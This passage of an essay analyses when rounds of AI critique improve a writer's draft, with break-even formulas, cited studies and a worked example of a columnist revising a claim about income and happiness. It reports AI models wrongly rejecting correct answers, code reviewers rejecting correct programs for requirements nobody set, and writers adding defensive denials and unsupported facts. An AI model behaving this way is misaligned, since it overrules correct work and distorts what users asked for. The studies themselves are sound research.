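The harm depends heavily on how readily the writer accepts objections. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), a Gemini model answered 52 of 100 olympiad problems correctly. When it reviewed its own answers, it wrongly rejected 18 of those 52, while a model from another developer wrongly rejected only one. The self-review still raised the score to 58, because the model corrected nine wrong answers and ignored 15 of its 18 wrong rejections. It acted on the other three and made those answers wrong. A writer who accepted every objection could have lost all 18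 correct answers and ended with 43.

### Unequal costs, for a novice and an expert

The ordinary break-even accuracy treats a lost true claim and a surviving false one as equally bad. In a column about drug doses, a false claim may be far worse. In a paper that reports a real discovery, losing the true claim may be worse. Let λ be how many times worse it is to lose a true claim than to keep a false one. Another round then pays only if

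(1 − a)r > λah + c

As before, a is accuracy, r the recovery rate and h the harm rate, so the round corrects a share (1 − a)r of the claims and spoils a share ah. The cost of the round is c, measured in corrected false claims and divided by the number of claims. Solving for a gives

a < (r − c) / (r + λh)

With λ = 1 and c = 0, this is the ordinary break-even accuracy.

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people switched 48 percent of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, and 34 percent of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. If the AI is right about 80 percent of claims, the recovery rate is 0.8 × 48, or 38.4 percent, and the harm rate is 0.2 × 34, or 6.8 percent. Suppose a novice and an expert each bring 20 claims. Both think losing a true claim is twice as bad as keeping a false one, and both think correcting one false claim is worth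 the effort of a round, so c is 1/20.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| True claims at the start | 10 | 18 |
| False claims corrected | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| True claims lost | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Net value, in corrected claims | +1.5 | −2.7 |

With these numbers, a round of critique is worthwhile only when accuracy is below 64 percent. The novice should therefore do one round, which raises accuracy from 50 to 66 percent, and then stop. A novice who used the ordinary break-even accuracy of 85 percent would have continued.

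The expert could ask about the five claims that seem most doubtful, but should not put all 20 through a round. If those five include both false claims, and the losses from the round are a quarter as large, the net value is about +0.1. If the expert doubts the wrong claims, the net value is negative.

A different λ can change the decision. If keeping a false claim were five times worse than losing a true one, λ would be 0.2, and the full round would be worthwhile for the expert as long as the effort it took was worth less than about half a correction.

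Giving both people the same rates is a simplification. Experienced tutors in *AI Knows Best?* (2025) sometimes rejected correct suggestions. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), experts who received AI advice on every case accepted 56.7 percent of it at first and 41.4 percent later. If experts become less likely to accept good and bad advice alike, both rates fall in proportion, so the round does less good and less harm, and the ordinary break-even accuracy stays the same. It rises only if experts reject bad advice more often than good advice.

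### While a round brings something to check

Mara can't measure her rates, but she can see whether a round of critique has given her a fact to look up or an argument to test. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) offers some support for continuing only while rounds do this. It examined AI systems that make a series of decisions about a patient. After a system's first error, a bare rejection led to a defensible decision in 15 percent of cases, while a correction with clinical content did so in 56 percent. Even with the detailed correction, the system fixed the error but soon made a new, potentially unsafe one in 21 percent of cases.

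Schmitt and colleagues also found that independent computer checks helped most when a draft contained concrete claims. Several times, these checks found counterexamples, which further discussion could not have refuted.

This rule suits a columnist better than the others because she can apply it without a score or an estimate of the rates. But it can lead her to stop too soon. A column can mislead through its emphasis even if every sentence is true, and a critic who points that out gives her nothing to look up. The rule can also lead her to continue too long on a large subject, where the critic can always find another contrary study.

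### Keeping rejected objections away from the writer

When a model does the revising, an objection can cause damage even after someone has decided to ignore it. Chang noticed this with business plans. One draft contained the goal "Reduce average processing time from 14 days to five by December 31." When a model expanded the draft into a report, it added that delivering the technology alone "would not demonstrate that the project's objectives have been achieved", although the draft had not claimed that it would.

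Chang had GPT-6.1 Sol expand 25 such drafts into reports of about 500 words for a supervisor. A DeepSeek model then counted the defensive statements added to each report, such as denials of claims nobody had made.

| Method | Defensive statements | Unsupported facts | Original claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand the draft directly | 59 | 2 | 80.35% |
| Add "Avoid defensive writing" | 7 | 51 | 78.19% |
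| Keep reviewer, filter and writer apart | 2 | 0 | 93.12% |

The simple instruction removed most of the defensive statements, but the reports contained 51 unsupported facts and slightly fewer of the original claims. Some of the defensiveness only changed form. For example, the report on processing times now recommended judging the project by "operational improvements" as well as by whether the technology was finished. That is more positive, but it still answers an objection nobody had raised.

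The third method uses three separate copies of the model as a reviewer, a filter and a writer. The reviewer reads the draft and writes specific questions, each about a single issue. For each question, the filter estimates how likely an ordinary, knowledgeable reader is to misunderstand or challenge the claim. If the estimate is above a threshold, normally 50 percent, the filter rewords the question as a point to explain and passes it on. The writer receives only the draft, the task and the approved points. It is instructed to stay within the draft's evidence and not to weaken any other claim. Useful follow-up questions go into a separate section on future work, which the user can delete.

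Chang had also tried a simpler arrangement, in which the writer received every objection with its probability and an instruction to ignore the unlikely ones. An objection with a probability of 10 percent still ended up in the report. Chang thinks this happened because models tend to reuse whatever is in their context, even if it is irrelevant, and the unlikely objections were still there. Chang reports that defensiveness fell when the writer saw only the likely objections, which is plausible, but gives no counts for the comparison.

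The form of the approved points also affected how many unrelated claims the writer kept. It kept 40 percent when each point mixed several issues, 70 percent when each point covered one issue, and 88 percent with the instruction not to weaken other claims.

A one-sentence instruction did about as well as the three copies. Chang told the writer that it need not consider doubts or claims missing from the draft. This left one defensive statement and kept 487 of the 509 original claims (96 percent). Separate copies are therefore worth the trouble mainly when the user wants some objections answered.

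These results come from a single author, short reports and an AI assessor, and no human writers took part. The final test used the same 25 drafts on which Chang had compared the instructions, so the method may do worse on new ones. A more important problem for accuracy is that the filter selects the objections readers are likely to raise, which may not be the correct ones. A wrong figure that no ordinary reader would question could remain in the report. Nobody checked whether the original claims were true, so keeping 93 percent of them is not necessarily an improvement.

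### One draft from start to finish

These results suggest a procedure for Mara. Researchers have tested parts of it, mostly on models, but nobody has tested the whole with human writers. Suppose her draft says:

"On average, more money goes with more happiness, well past $75,000 a year. The difference is large. A raise will make you happier."

Before asking for critique, she writes down the three claims and her confidence in each (90, 70 and 80 percent). This gives her something to compare with later, but the step is only inferred, and no experiment shows that it improves revisions. A fall in confidence would not by itself mean that the critique had misled her. In the opening conversations of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, average confidence fell from 89 to 85 percent while accuracy rose from 50 to 69 percent.

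Mara then opens a new conversation and asks once for specific objections, each about one sentence and supported by evidence. She doesn't ask for a rewrite. Chang tested single-issue objections and a separate reviewer, but only with an AI writer. One review misses some objections, so she could collect two lists for an important column, as long as both are about the original draft.

| Objection | What Mara finds | What she does |
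|---|---|---|
| The link is weak | The correlation is 0.09 | Replaces the second sentence |
| The data don't show what a raise would do | The researchers describe only associations | Softens the third sentence |
| The study covers only employed Americans | True | Names the group |
| The study leaves out low earners | False, since it includes household incomes of $15,000 | Nothing |
| People may misjudge their own moods | It would count equally against the opposite claim | Nothing |
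| Future studies may disagree | It comes with no evidence | Nothing |

She has to check whether each objection is new and relevant as well as true. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) examined 100 limitations that an AI system had reported in papers but that were not on a reference list. Only 13 were factually wrong, but 20 repeated limitations the papers already acknowledged. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes models that rejected correct programs for failing to meet requirements nobody had set. The evidence for this sorting step is partial. Students who had to give a reason for every decision accepted fewer flawed suggestions, but nobody told them to sort by evidence.

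Mara now changes only what the first three objections touch:

"Among employed Americans, people with higher incomes are slightly happier on average, even well past $75,000 a year. Median happiness is only about five points higher, on a 100-point scale, at a household income of $250,000 than at $15,000. A raise may make you happier, but the study doesn't show this because it compared different people with different incomes."

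Chang's instruction not to weaken other claims supports this restraint for models, but the claim that it also helps people is an inference. If Mara had a model make the edits, she would start a new conversation and give it only the three objections she accepted.

Finally, she compares the new version with the original and her notes. She is still 90 percent sure of the first claim, though she has narrowed its scope. She has reversed the second and softened the third, each because of something she looked up. If she had found a "perhaps" she couldn't trace to the table, she would have restored the old wording. Hammar and colleagues' system made this comparison automatically with its tests, but no experiment has measured how well writers do it by eye.

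She doesn't paste the new version back in for another list. The revision added one new fact, the five-point difference, and she can check that in the paper.
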